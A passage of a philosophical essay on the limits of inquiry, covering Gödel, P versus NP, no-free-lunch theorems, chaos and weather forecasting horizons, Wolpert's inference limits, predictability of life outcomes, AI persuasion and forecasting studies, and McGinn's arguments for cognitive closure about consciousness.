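Charlesworth objects that even this either-or conclusion assumes infallible people who reason only by formal rules. The assumption cannot be usefully approximate, because a formal system with a single contradiction can prove everything, including its own consistency. This objection seems correct about real people. Gödel's conclusion is more plausible for an idealised mathematician who never makes a mistake, but it isn't clear what that shows about real people. Charlesworth offers a theorem that reaches a similar either-or conclusion without these assumptions, and applies it to groups as well as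 individuals.

If a computer could simulate human reasoning, Turing's limit applies to people and machines alike.

### The cost of finding an answer

A program can determine whether a statement has a proof of at most a million symbols by checking every string up to that length. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, though, the number of such strings has about 1.7 million digits.

In a 1956 letter, Gödel asked the mathematician John von Neumann how fast the work of finding a proof has to grow with the proof's length. He wrote that if a machine could find a proof of n symbols in roughly n or n² steps, it could replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions.

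Computer scientists now ask this about two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. A problem is in P if some algorithm always solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time.

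One problem in NP, 3-SAT, is to decide whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies every condition on a long list. Each condition mentions three switches, for example "switch 7 is on, or switch 12 is off, or switch 30 is on". Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading down the list, but failing to find a setting that works does not prove that none exists.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether P = NP. 3-SAT is *NP-complete*, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, including Gödel's question about finding proofs of a given length. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, and so that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it since the question took its modern form in 1971. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) mentions three theorems that rule out whole families of proof techniques.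 A claim that some problem in NP is intractable therefore usually rests on a conjecture, though a well-supported one.

### Four hundred switches and the observable universe

The crudest way to solve 3-SAT is to try every setting of the switches. With 400 switches there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, settings. A computer trying a billion billion settings a second would get through all those for 60 switches in a little over a second, but would take about 40,000 years for 100 switches.

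Physics limits how much faster hardware can get. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through in a second. A kilogram of matter with all its energy devoted to computing could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If each setting took only one operation to try, it could try every setting of 168 switches in a second, but 400 switches would take around 10⁶² years. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the same principle to the whole observable universe and estimated that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, which is too few to try even half the settings of 400 switches.

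A machine a million times faster could handle only about 20 more switches in the same time. Each extra switch doubles the work, and 20 doublings multiply it by about a million.

This limit is bounded, and it is universal if the physics is right. But it applies only to trying every setting, and there are faster ways to solve 3-SAT. One randomised method, known since 2011, needs at most about 1.31ⁿ steps for n switches. For 400 switches that is around 10⁴⁷ steps, which is a tiny fraction of 10¹²⁰ but still far too many for real computers.

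Computer scientists had long assumed that every algorithm for 3-SAT must take exponentially many steps in the worst case, an assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Eurasia Review reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced algorithms in October 2026 that would refute it. Outside experts were still examining the claims, and even if correct, the algorithms would not show that P = NP.

Whether an algorithm is polynomial or exponential is also only a rough guide to whether it is fast enough to use. At n = 400, a polynomial algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 10²⁶⁰ steps, while an exponential algorithm that took 1.01ⁿ steps would need about 53 steps.

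### Worst cases and good enough answers

NP-completeness concerns a problem's hardest cases. The cases people want to solve are often much easier, because they have structure that an algorithm can use. An example is the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of places. Its yes-or-no version, whether a round trip within a given length exists, is NP-complete.

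Eurasia Review describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. There are too many possible trips to check one by one, as their number has nearly 99,000 digits. Yet in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units, and in May 2004 researchers completed a proof that no shorter route exists. The computation was spread across many machines and took the equivalent of about 85 years on one of their processors. It was possible because a single mathematical argument can rule out an enormous number of trips at once.

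A driver who, like Simon's satisficer, wanted only a good enough route would not have needed to wait for the proof. By June 2003 the researchers knew that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's route was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, too long.

Good approximations are not always available. In 3-SAT, a condition on three different switches fails in only one of the eight ways to set them, so random settings satisfy seven eighths of such conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that a fast algorithm that could guarantee any larger fixed fraction, whenever all the conditions can hold together, could be used to solve NP-complete problems quickly. Approximation also doesn't help someone who needs a proof, since a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Encryption depends on keys that are hard to find even in typical cases, and a key that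 is 99% correct does not decrypt the message. The replies about typical cases and approximate answers are strong for delivery routes, but anyone who applies them to scientific inquiry in general has to show that its problems are also usually tractable or have useful approximate answers.

### No free lunch

Some arguments for a limit on rational inquiry rest on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, due mainly to David Wolpert. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary, the theorems show that all learning algorithms perform equally well when every problem is equally likely.

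Suppose that each day is either wet or dry, and that all eight possible sequences for three days are equally likely. If the first two days are dry, two equally likely sequences remain, one with a dry third day and one with a wet third day. A forecaster who expects the pattern to continue, one who expects it to break, and one who tosses a coin will each be right half the time. If all longer sequences are equally likely too, the chance of rain after a thousand dry days is still one half.

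The same happens in a search for the highest point of a landscape if every assignment of heights to places is equally likely. The heights already measured carry no information about the height of the next place, so walking uphill is no better than walking downhill. The theorem covers every learner and every search method, so neither intelligence nor computing power helps.

The weak point is the assumption that all problems are equally likely, because it amounts to assuming that the world is almost certainly noise. In any given code, fewer than one in a thousand strings of zeros and ones has a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. But in our world, a few equations describe the motions of the planets over centuries, and two points on the ground a metre apart are usually at nearly the same height. Methods that exploit such regularities do better than methods that ignore them.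 Critics who use the theorems or the time search takes to argue against an intelligence explosion therefore have to show that the relevant problems lack such regularities.

The theorems show that data alone never favour one prediction over another, so a learner also has to assume something about which worlds are more likely. Brcic and Yampolskiy connect this with David Hume's problem of induction. The success of past predictions supports the next one only if the future resembles the past, and past success cannot establish that without circular reasoning. Treating every possible world as equally likely is also an assumption, and anyone who believed it would have no reason to expect the floor to hold at their next step.

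## Events that cannot be predicted or observed

Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a given afternoon next year. Small errors in measuring the present may grow until they ruin a forecast. An event may also be random, so that nothing before it determines whether it will happen. The evidence of an event may have disappeared, or the event may be so far away that its light will never reach us. The forecaster may also be part of what she is trying to forecast. Better instruments help with growing errors up to a point, but they cannot make a truly random event predictable.

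### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they reach a certain size. Halving the initial error then keeps the forecast useful for two more days. Reducing the error a thousandfold, which takes about ten halvings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), adds about 20 days, and reducing it a millionfold adds about 40. Adding a year would require reducing it by a factor of about 10⁵⁵. An initial error of one metre would have to shrink to a length 10⁴⁰ times smaller than an atomic nucleus.

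Budanur and Kantz (2022), in *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations*, give the general rule: to predict further ahead by a time t, one has to divide the initial error by e^(λt), where λ is the rate at which errors grow. The required precision rises very fast but is always finite, so chaos of this ordinary kind sets no limit in principle on how far ahead one can predict, as *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) notes. For a given initial error, however, prediction is limited for every reasoner, because better reasoning cannot make up for imprecise measurements.

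The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, although du Bois-Reymond took astronomers' knowledge of them as his model of perfect prediction. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years.

### Lorenz's finite horizon

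In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to predict than an ordinary chaotic system. Storms contain clouds and clouds contain eddies, and errors about small things grow faster than errors about large ones and then spread upwards. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates the argument with a forecaster who has perfect observations but whose computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose the model can forecast large storms seven days ahead. Halving the width of the boxes confines the errors to smaller scales, but if errors there grow twice as fast, the forecaster gains only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days. Further halvings cannot extend the forecast beyond 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 days, however small the boxes get.

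If Lorenz is right, the limit is universal and holds in principle. Avoiding it would require an initial error of exactly zero, which no measurement achieves.

The argument depends on how much faster errors grow at smaller scales. If they grew equally fast at every scale, each halving would add the same number of days and the total would increase without limit. Lorenz took his growth rates from a simplified model. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* gives the main objection, that the model combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with a distribution of energy best known from three-dimensional turbulence. Palmer adds that in 2024 nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, have a finite horizon.

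In Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, critics of Palmer replied that friction between molecules damps out the flap of a butterfly's wings long before it could affect a tornado. That may be true of a butterfly, but the disturbance from a thundercloud is much harder to damp. Friction does mean that eddies have a smallest size, below which only ordinary chaos remains. This makes little practical difference, because if the smallest errors double every second, measuring them a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten seconds.

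### Fitting the weather after the fact

The familiar two-week estimate of how far ahead weather can be predicted is older than Lorenz's paper. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to Jule Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Later simulations put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Vonich and Hakim think the limit is probably beyond 30 days.

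Their evidence comes from GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of weather data to predict the global atmosphere six hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by using each output as the next input. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the network produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute and did better than the most accurate conventional systems of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. Unlike most conventional models, it can also be used to calculate, with little computation, which changes to the starting state would have reduced a forecast's error.

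Vonich and Hakim began with a standard reconstruction of the weather at a given moment, ran GraphCast forward, and compared the forecast with the actual weather. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process hundreds of times, extending the forecast period from two days to 14. They did this for two starting times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. At day ten, the adjustments had cut the squared error by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the fit to 32 days. Those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days and stayed detectably better than the unadjusted ones for 33.

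Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting states exist. A good starting state would be consistent with Lorenz's argument if it described the atmosphere perfectly. But the starting states in the version of GraphCast they used leave out nearly everything smaller than about 100 kilometres. If errors at small scales ruin every forecast within two weeks, it is odd that any such state produces a forecast that stays good for a month.

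The most likely explanation is that the fit added information about the later weather to the starting state, since a starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers. Vonich and Hakim reply that this is only 1.6% of the numbers a 32-day forecast has to match. They also argue that the average adjustment makes physical sense, because it strengthens a tropical circulation that the reconstruction appears to underestimate, based on weather balloon data. But adding this average adjustment to the starting states reduced the error by only 1–2%, and it is the closest thing here to a correction one could make in advance.

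The forecasts fitted over 14 days also stayed more accurate than the unadjusted ones until about day 30, although the fit did not cover the last two weeks. This is less impressive than it looks, because the fit had kept those forecasts close to the real weather until day 14. From then on, they were in much the same position as ordinary forecasts that start on day 14.

If the adjusted states were simply more accurate, they should help other models about as much. But in Pangu-Weather, a differently built neural network, they helped most at day four, when they reduced the error by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), Vonich and Hakim left the starting states alone and adjusted the network instead, separately for each of 36 dates. Over ten days this reduced GraphCast's error by 76%,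 almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting states. The improvement therefore does not show whether the error came from the starting state or the model, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure of their 30-day interpretation.

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for testing Lorenz's claim. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that neural weather models lack the rapid growth of tiny errors because their training data omit small, fast motions. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a day at a time is skilful for 9.3 days, but the hourly version, which is much more sensitive to tiny errors, as physical models are, is skilful for only 2.0 days. GraphCast's month of skill may therefore reflect a smoother atmosphere than the real one. I would not put much weight on the exact figure of two weeks, but the GraphCast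 experiments are weak evidence against a finite horizon.

Another claim about the limits of forecasting has held up less well. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but neural networks do it with about 40. The estimate was for a method that searches the records for a day almost identical to today, and it was little guide to methods nobody had tried yet.

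How far ahead we can forecast also depends on what we want to predict. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere and ignore the details. Five to six weeks ahead, it did better on several measures than the leading physics-based system. A farmer can use a forecast of an unusually dry month even if nobody can predict which afternoons will be wet.

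### Random events

Hospitals use technetium-99m, a radioactive substance, for medical scans. Half of its atoms decay within about six hours, but according to quantum mechanics, no one could predict from any measurement of a particular atom whether it will be among them.

Physicists disagree about whether such events are truly random. They are random under the standard interpretation. In David Bohm's version of the theory, particles have exact positions that determine everything they do, but the theory implies that nobody can know those positions well enough to make better predictions than the quantum probabilities allow. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of reality, and an observer can't predict which one she will see. Prediction is equally limited under all three, so this limit doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic.

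If quantum mechanics is right, no one can predict, even in principle, exactly when a particular atom will decay. This limit applies only to predicting individual events. The number of decays in a large sample can be predicted very accurately, and anyone with a detector can find out afterwards when an atom decayed.

Chaos can make such tiny events matter. If an error the width of an atom doubled every two days, it would reach 1,000 kilometres in about 106 days. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that even ordinary chaos, without Lorenz's argument, would prevent detailed weather forecasts more than a few months ahead, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum size for the initial error.

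### Lost evidence and distant galaxies

The light that bounced off du Bois-Reymond's head in 1872 and escaped through a window is now about 154 light years away. Nobody can overtake it, so any information it carried about the number of his hairs is unavailable to anyone on Earth, although under the laws of physics that information may still exist.

Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a more general way of losing evidence. If a process turns different starting points into the same result, no one can identify the starting point from the result, however much data they have about it. Someone who learns only that two numbers add up to 7 cannot tell whether they were 3 and 4 or 2 and 5.

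Running the laws of physics backwards usually doesn't help to reconstruct the past, because friction and the spread of heat smooth out differences, so tiny errors grow explosively in a backwards calculation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks to work out past weather from present weather, and one was skilful to 6.5 days back because it ignored small details, which are the first to be lost. A matching network that predicted future weather did better, with skill to 9.1 days ahead. Weather station records would have been a much better guide to the past than the backwards network.

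It is hard to prove that no trace of an event survives. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 charred a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum, and they tend to crumble when unrolled. In 2023 three students used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages from one that was still rolled up. A claim that evidence is lost for good is more convincing for the milk than for the scroll, but it always has to rule out such methods, including ones nobody has invented.

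Distance can also put evidence out of reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, light leaving today from a galaxy more than about 16 billion light years away will never reach us. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, so roughly 95% of its volume lies beyond the 16 billion light year limit. Astronomers can see many of the galaxies there as they were billions of years ago, but will never see them as they are now. This assumes that the acceleration continues, since more of the light would reach us if it faded.

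This limit depends on where the inquirer is. Someone living in one of those galaxies could easily observe it. An astronaut who fell into a large black hole could look around inside for a while, but could not send a report out.

What can be observed also depends on when the observer lives. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Robert Scherrer pointed out in 2007 that in about 100 billion years the other galaxies will have moved out of sight, and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang will be too stretched to detect. Astronomers of that time could do everything right and still conclude that the universe was a single, unchanging collection of stars. Old records would help them if any survived.

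### Predictors inside the world they predict

Wolpert (2007) proved in *Physical limits of inference* that no device inside a universe can correctly infer everything about it. He defines an inference device as anything in the universe that someone can set up to address a question and that then reaches a conclusion, which we can take to be yes or no. This includes a weather computer and a person trying to remember whether she locked the door.

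In a complete possible history u of the universe, the device has setup X(u) and gives answer Y(u), which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a yes-or-no fact Γ only if some setup x guarantees the right answer, so that Y(u) = Γ(u) in every history where X(u) = x. If Γ is the fact that the device will answer no, then Γ(u) = −Y(u), and no setup can make Y(u) equal to −Y(u). So nobody can correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?"

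The same argument applies to a pair of devices. Suppose A has to predict whether B will answer yes, and B has to predict whether A will answer no. If A is right, their answers match, and if B is right, their answers differ. One of them must be wrong, so if two devices can be set up independently, at most one can infer the other's answers. Wolpert also defines strong inference devices, the counterpart of computers that can simulate any other computer, and shows that no universe can contain more than one.

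The theorem assumes only that the device is part of the universe and can give either answer, and it defines inference as getting the answer right every time. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) emphasises that the results do not depend on the laws of nature and would hold even in a finite universe with no quantum mechanics and no chaos. The imaginary mind that du Bois-Reymond borrowed from Laplace is exempt from the theorem only if it observes the universe from outside.

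This is a principled and universal limit on omniscience, but it puts no subject out of reach. A bystander can easily predict what a device will answer, as long as the device isn't also trying to predict the bystander. The question is difficult only for the device it is about, just as Lucas is the only one who cannot consistently assert the sentence about him.

Public forecasts run into a similar problem, because people react to them. Suppose a forecast that x% of drivers will take a bridge leads 80 − x/2% to take it, because expecting heavy traffic puts some drivers off. A forecast of 80% then sends only 40% over the bridge, and a forecast of 40% sends 60%, but a forecast of 53⅓% comes true. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast of an election exists whenever voters' response changes smoothly with the forecast, though finding it requires knowing how they will respond.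 A yes-or-no question may have no accurate public forecast, as when a child will do the opposite of whatever he is told he will do.

### How predictable are people's lives?

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study when the child was 15. The outcomes included the child's school grades, material hardship, and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams data on 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family. The teams built their models using the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored them on families whose outcomes they had not seen.

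The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for every family. The best models scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. The best models also did only slightly better than a simple model that used four variables.

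The teams used many different techniques and went wrong on much the same families, which suggests that better algorithms would not have helped much. But they all had the same data, so we cannot tell from their results whether family life is largely random or the surveys missed the causes of what happened.

Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues followed this up by interviewing 40 of the families at length, and published the results in 2024. Some influences on the children's lives came after the surveys the teams used. Others had been there all along, but the survey questions either didn't cover them or were too coarse to capture them. Lundberg and his colleagues also note that even a large study may contain too few families for an algorithm to learn complicated patterns.

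Statisticians call the error that would remain after making the best possible use of a given set of variables "irreducible", but adding a new survey question can reduce it. Lundberg and colleagues expect unpredictability to persist in many such tasks even with large datasets. This is plausible because a survey of a nine-year-old can't ask about an accident he will have at twelve. The Challenge establishes a limit on predicting six years ahead from those surveys, but not how well someone with better data could predict the families' outcomes.

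### Forecasting and persuasion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claimed that in some areas people already perform close to the limit set by irreducible error, which is unavoidable error due to randomness in the phenomenon itself. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

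*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four later experiments on persuasion in general, with 18,978 conversations. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

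This does not strictly refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against one's own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor had applied that condition before this result, when they dismissed an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus because people often give to charity voluntarily. A direct test would have to measure whether AI is better than trained people at persuading someone to, say, hand over their savings, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve it.

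The reason behind the prediction looks much weaker, though. If expert persuaders were close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI should not have beaten them so reliably at ordinary persuasion. Perhaps the limit is lower for persuading people to harm themselves, but that needs a separate argument. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to how quickly it supplies large amounts of information. After coaching, experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Narayanan and Kapoor had accepted that people are slow, but thought this didn't matter in most areas.

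The evidence on forecasting is less clear. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a regular cup in which entrants estimate the probabilities of events such as coups and military strikes over the following weeks or months. In the summer of 2025, an AI system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, a strong result for a machine, and AI systems have improved a good deal since. But even first place in a single cup would not refute the prediction, because luck matters over a few dozen questions and the prediction is mainly about teams. A better test would compare AI with skilled teams over several hundred questions.

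A narrow human lead doesn't show that people are near the limit either. In tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found volunteers who forecast much better than the rest, and better still in teams, so the average forecaster's record was not the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen. If AI did better only because it was better calibrated, they could say that its lead was not meaningful, but someone who relied on the forecasts to make decisions would probably disagree.

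## Answers the human mind may be unable to grasp

Some philosophers think that certain questions have ordinary answers that nobody could formulate, because human minds cannot form the concepts the answers require. By contrast, a forecaster who cannot predict an election still knows that the answer will be the name of one of the candidates.

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into *problems*, which human minds can in principle solve, and *mysteries*, which they cannot. A long record of failure does not make a question a mystery. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) gives the example of heredity, which was a problem, not a mystery, even before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Whether a question is a mystery also depends on the kind of mind trying to answer it, so a scientist from another planet might find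 some human mysteries easy.

Chomsky thinks children learn to talk so quickly because they have an inborn grammar, which suits only some possible languages. By analogy, he supposes that people have an inborn "science-forming faculty" that suits only some possible theories, so some true theories probably lie outside its range. He does not regard this limit as bad luck. In a passage quoted in McGinn's *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), he says that a mind able to deal with every sort of problem would deal with all of them equally badly.

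That last claim resembles the no-free-lunch theorems and has the same weakness, because specialising is a disadvantage only if the world contains the problems that the specialist is worse at solving. The comparison with language also supports less than Chomsky needs. An adult faced with a language that did not fit our inborn grammar could study it as a scientist would and slowly work out its rules. McGinn, who largely agrees with Chomsky, calls this kind of handicap a *bias*. He reserves *closure*, which a mystery requires, for cases where no other faculty can make up for the handicap.

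### Fodor's argument from structure

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite mind is "epistemically bounded", meaning that its organisation prevents it from having some significant beliefs. Vlerick sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. The human mind has a built-in structure. Things with no structure of this kind, such as bricks, have no beliefs.
2. A built-in structure restricts which beliefs a mind can have.
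3. A mind that cannot have certain beliefs is closed to some truths about the world.
4. The human mind is therefore closed to some truths about the world.

Vlerick rejects step 3 because the same thing can be represented in several ways. Another species might have thoughts that no human could think, but those thoughts could be about things that people describe in their own way. For example, Boudry and colleagues point out that physicists can describe a quantum system with a wave function or with a Wigner function, which works like a table of probabilities except that some entries can be negative. The two descriptions look very different but give the same predictions, so someone who could think only in wave functions could still make all of them.

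Turing machines provide another reason to doubt step 3. Each has a definite structure, but a universal Turing machine can simulate any other computer. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and people like universal computers. This comparison is about calculation, and a mind that could calculate anything might still lack some concepts, but Fodor would need to explain why.

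Fodor also said he could not see how any plausible theory of the mind could guarantee that the mind is unbounded. That may be right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the mind has limits. His conclusion is still quite plausible, though it doesn't identify any truth that people cannot reach.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) tries to identify an answer that the human mind cannot grasp. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if the ways that mind forms concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind of the kind David Hume thought people had, whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind might notice that the gas in a sealed jar presses harder on the walls as it gets warmer, and wonder why. The gas consists of molecules, which move faster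 as it warms and so hit the walls harder and more often. But the Humean mind cannot form the idea of something too small to perceive, so the behavior of gases will always be a mystery to it, despite having an ordinary explanation.

McGinn thinks that people are in the same position with regard to consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains consciousness. Otherwise the link between brain states and experiences would be a miracle or an inexplicable brute fact.
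2. Introspection cannot reveal P. A person can attend to a pain for as long as she likes without finding out how her brain produces it.
3. Perceiving the brain cannot reveal P. The senses present things laid out in space, and no arrangement of things in space seems able to explain an experience.
4. Inference from what people perceive in the brain will not give them the concept of P. Scientists form new concepts by extending old ones, as when they conceived of molecules as very small objects. To explain physical observations they need only more physical concepts of the same general kind, and P is not among them.
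5. People are therefore closed to P.

If this is right, the limit holds in principle, and greater intelligence would not remove it. McGinn says that our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still be stumped if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether another kind of mind could understand P. He also suspects that the true theory is fairly simple, since consciousness seems to have evolved long before language.

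In his first premise, McGinn differs from du Bois-Reymond, who thought even Laplace's imaginary mind would find the link between brain and experience unintelligible. McGinn thinks a mind with the right concepts would find it no stranger than the link between the liver and bile. His reason is that such a systematic connection cannot be a brute fact. But explanations in physics also end in basic laws, at least for now, and the philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that the laws connecting physical processes with experience may be basic too. If so, anyone who knew those laws would know everything about the connection, and there would be no hidden property P.

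The second premise is hard to dispute. People cannot tell by introspection even that the brain is involved, and Aristotle thought that sensation took place around the heart. But McGinn adds a more doubtful argument, based on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of bats, which find their way by echoes. A full theory of consciousness would explain the bat's experiences. McGinn says that people could not understand this theory without knowing what those experiences are like, which they cannot know because they have never had them. This assumes that one must be able to have an experience to understand an explanation of it. The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby was completely colour-blind, but he understood theories of colour vision. McGinn could answer that those theories leave out what red looks like, which is what needs explaining. But then it is unclear whether Nordby was missing part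 of the explanation or only the experience.

McGinn supports the third premise by inviting readers to imagine something they could see in a brain that would remove the mystery. He predicts, probably correctly, that they will fail. But he admits that this settles little, because scientists often explain their observations by things they cannot see.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which assumes that scientists start from physical observations of the brain alone. But they also use people's reports of what they experience. If someone looks at a face with one eye and a house with the other, she usually sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, although neither picture changes. Researchers look for brain activity that changes when her experience does. Their data include her experience, so the theories they infer need not be limited to explaining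 physical observations.

McGinn would probably reply that this method yields only correlations. We would still need a source for the concept that explains them, and he thinks no concept drawn from the physical or the mental side alone can connect it to the other. But he also concedes that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on either perception or introspection. He uses this point to explain how some mind, perhaps God's, could understand how brains produce consciousness, but he does not explain why people, who also have mathematical concepts, could not do the same. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has tried something like this with his integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a mathematical property of a system's causal structure. The theory is very controversial and may well be false, but its central concept could not be found by looking at a brain or by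 introspection.

### Understanding things by their parts

Four years later, McGinn proposed a more general reason why people cannot answer some questions. He conjectured that people understand a subject when they can break it down into simple elements that combine according to laws. He called this "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM. Water, for example, is liquid because its molecules attract each other but can still slide past one another. A speaker can understand a sentence she has never heard because she knows the words and the rules for combining them. Complicated figures in geometry consist of points and lines.

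He thought that several traditional questions of philosophy resist this treatment:

- **Consciousness:** an experience does not seem to be an assembly of nerve-cell firings.
- **The self:** a person does not seem to be a combination of bodily and mental characteristics.
- **Meaning:** the facts about a speaker's brain and behaviour do not seem to add up to her meaning something by a word.
- **Free will:** a free choice does not seem to be just the combined result of earlier events.
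- **A priori knowledge:** people know truths about numbers, but numbers do not act on them as tables and chairs do.
- **Knowledge in general:** people's beliefs about the world go far beyond the evidence of their senses.

He asks only that readers take this seriously and does not claim to prove any of it. His main evidence is that philosophers have made so little progress, and he predicts that they will still be having mostly the same disputes in a million years.

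Another explanation for the lack of progress is that people stop calling a question philosophical once they know how to answer it. McGinn replies that a question science takes over was never properly philosophical. This reply makes his hypothesis hard to test, because answering a question counts as evidence that it was not one of the mysteries.

A question may also be baffling because it makes no sense. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, compare the mind–body problem to the question of how an immortal soul enters and leaves the body, which has no answer if there are no souls. In 1989 McGinn denied that some unknowable property reconciled free will with the causes of our actions, and said that the concept was incoherent. By 1993 he counted free will among the questions whose answers people cannot grasp. Free will was equally baffling in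 both years, so bafflement alone cannot show whether a question has an answer beyond our grasp or is simply confused.

Vlerick objects that people do not always think in terms of parts and laws, and cites economics, epidemiology and climate science as exceptions. Climate science is a poor example, since climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes and apply the same laws to each. Quantum mechanics is a better one. Two particles can be "entangled", meaning that even a complete description of each particle does not determine the state of the pair. McGinn acknowledges that quantum physics does not fit his pattern, and says this is why people find it puzzling. But physicists discovered it anyway, so failing to fit the pattern does not put a theory out of reach.

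### Monkeys and electrons

Another argument for closure rests on a comparison with other animals. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, and McGinn says armadillos cannot solve problems in elementary arithmetic. The human brain evolved too, so it would be surprising if it had no similar limits.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that monkeys do not understand the questions about electrons either. People do seem to understand the question of how brains produce experience, and the monkey analogy gives no example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand its answer. At most, it suggests that there are questions people cannot ask.

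In 2003 the philosopher Uriah Kriegel argued that no creature could understand a question but be unable to understand its answer, because understanding a question means understanding its possible answers. This is plausible for some questions. For example, anyone who understands the question whether du Bois-Reymond had an even number of hairs understands both possible answers. If the same is true of all questions, people either can understand the answer to the mind–body problem or do not really understand the problem.

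Erhan Demircioglu defended McGinn against Kriegel in 2017. I think the most promising defence is that "why" and "how" questions work differently, because one can know what an answer must explain without having the concepts it will use. People wondered why children resemble their parents for thousands of years before anyone had the concept of a gene. Kriegel could reply that those people were capable of acquiring the concept. But the Humean mind cannot acquire the concepts it would need, and it still seems able to wonder why a warm gas presses harder on its jar. If that story is coherent, Kriegel's principle is too strong. The Humean mind is imaginary, however, and a real animal in its situation would be better evidence for closure.

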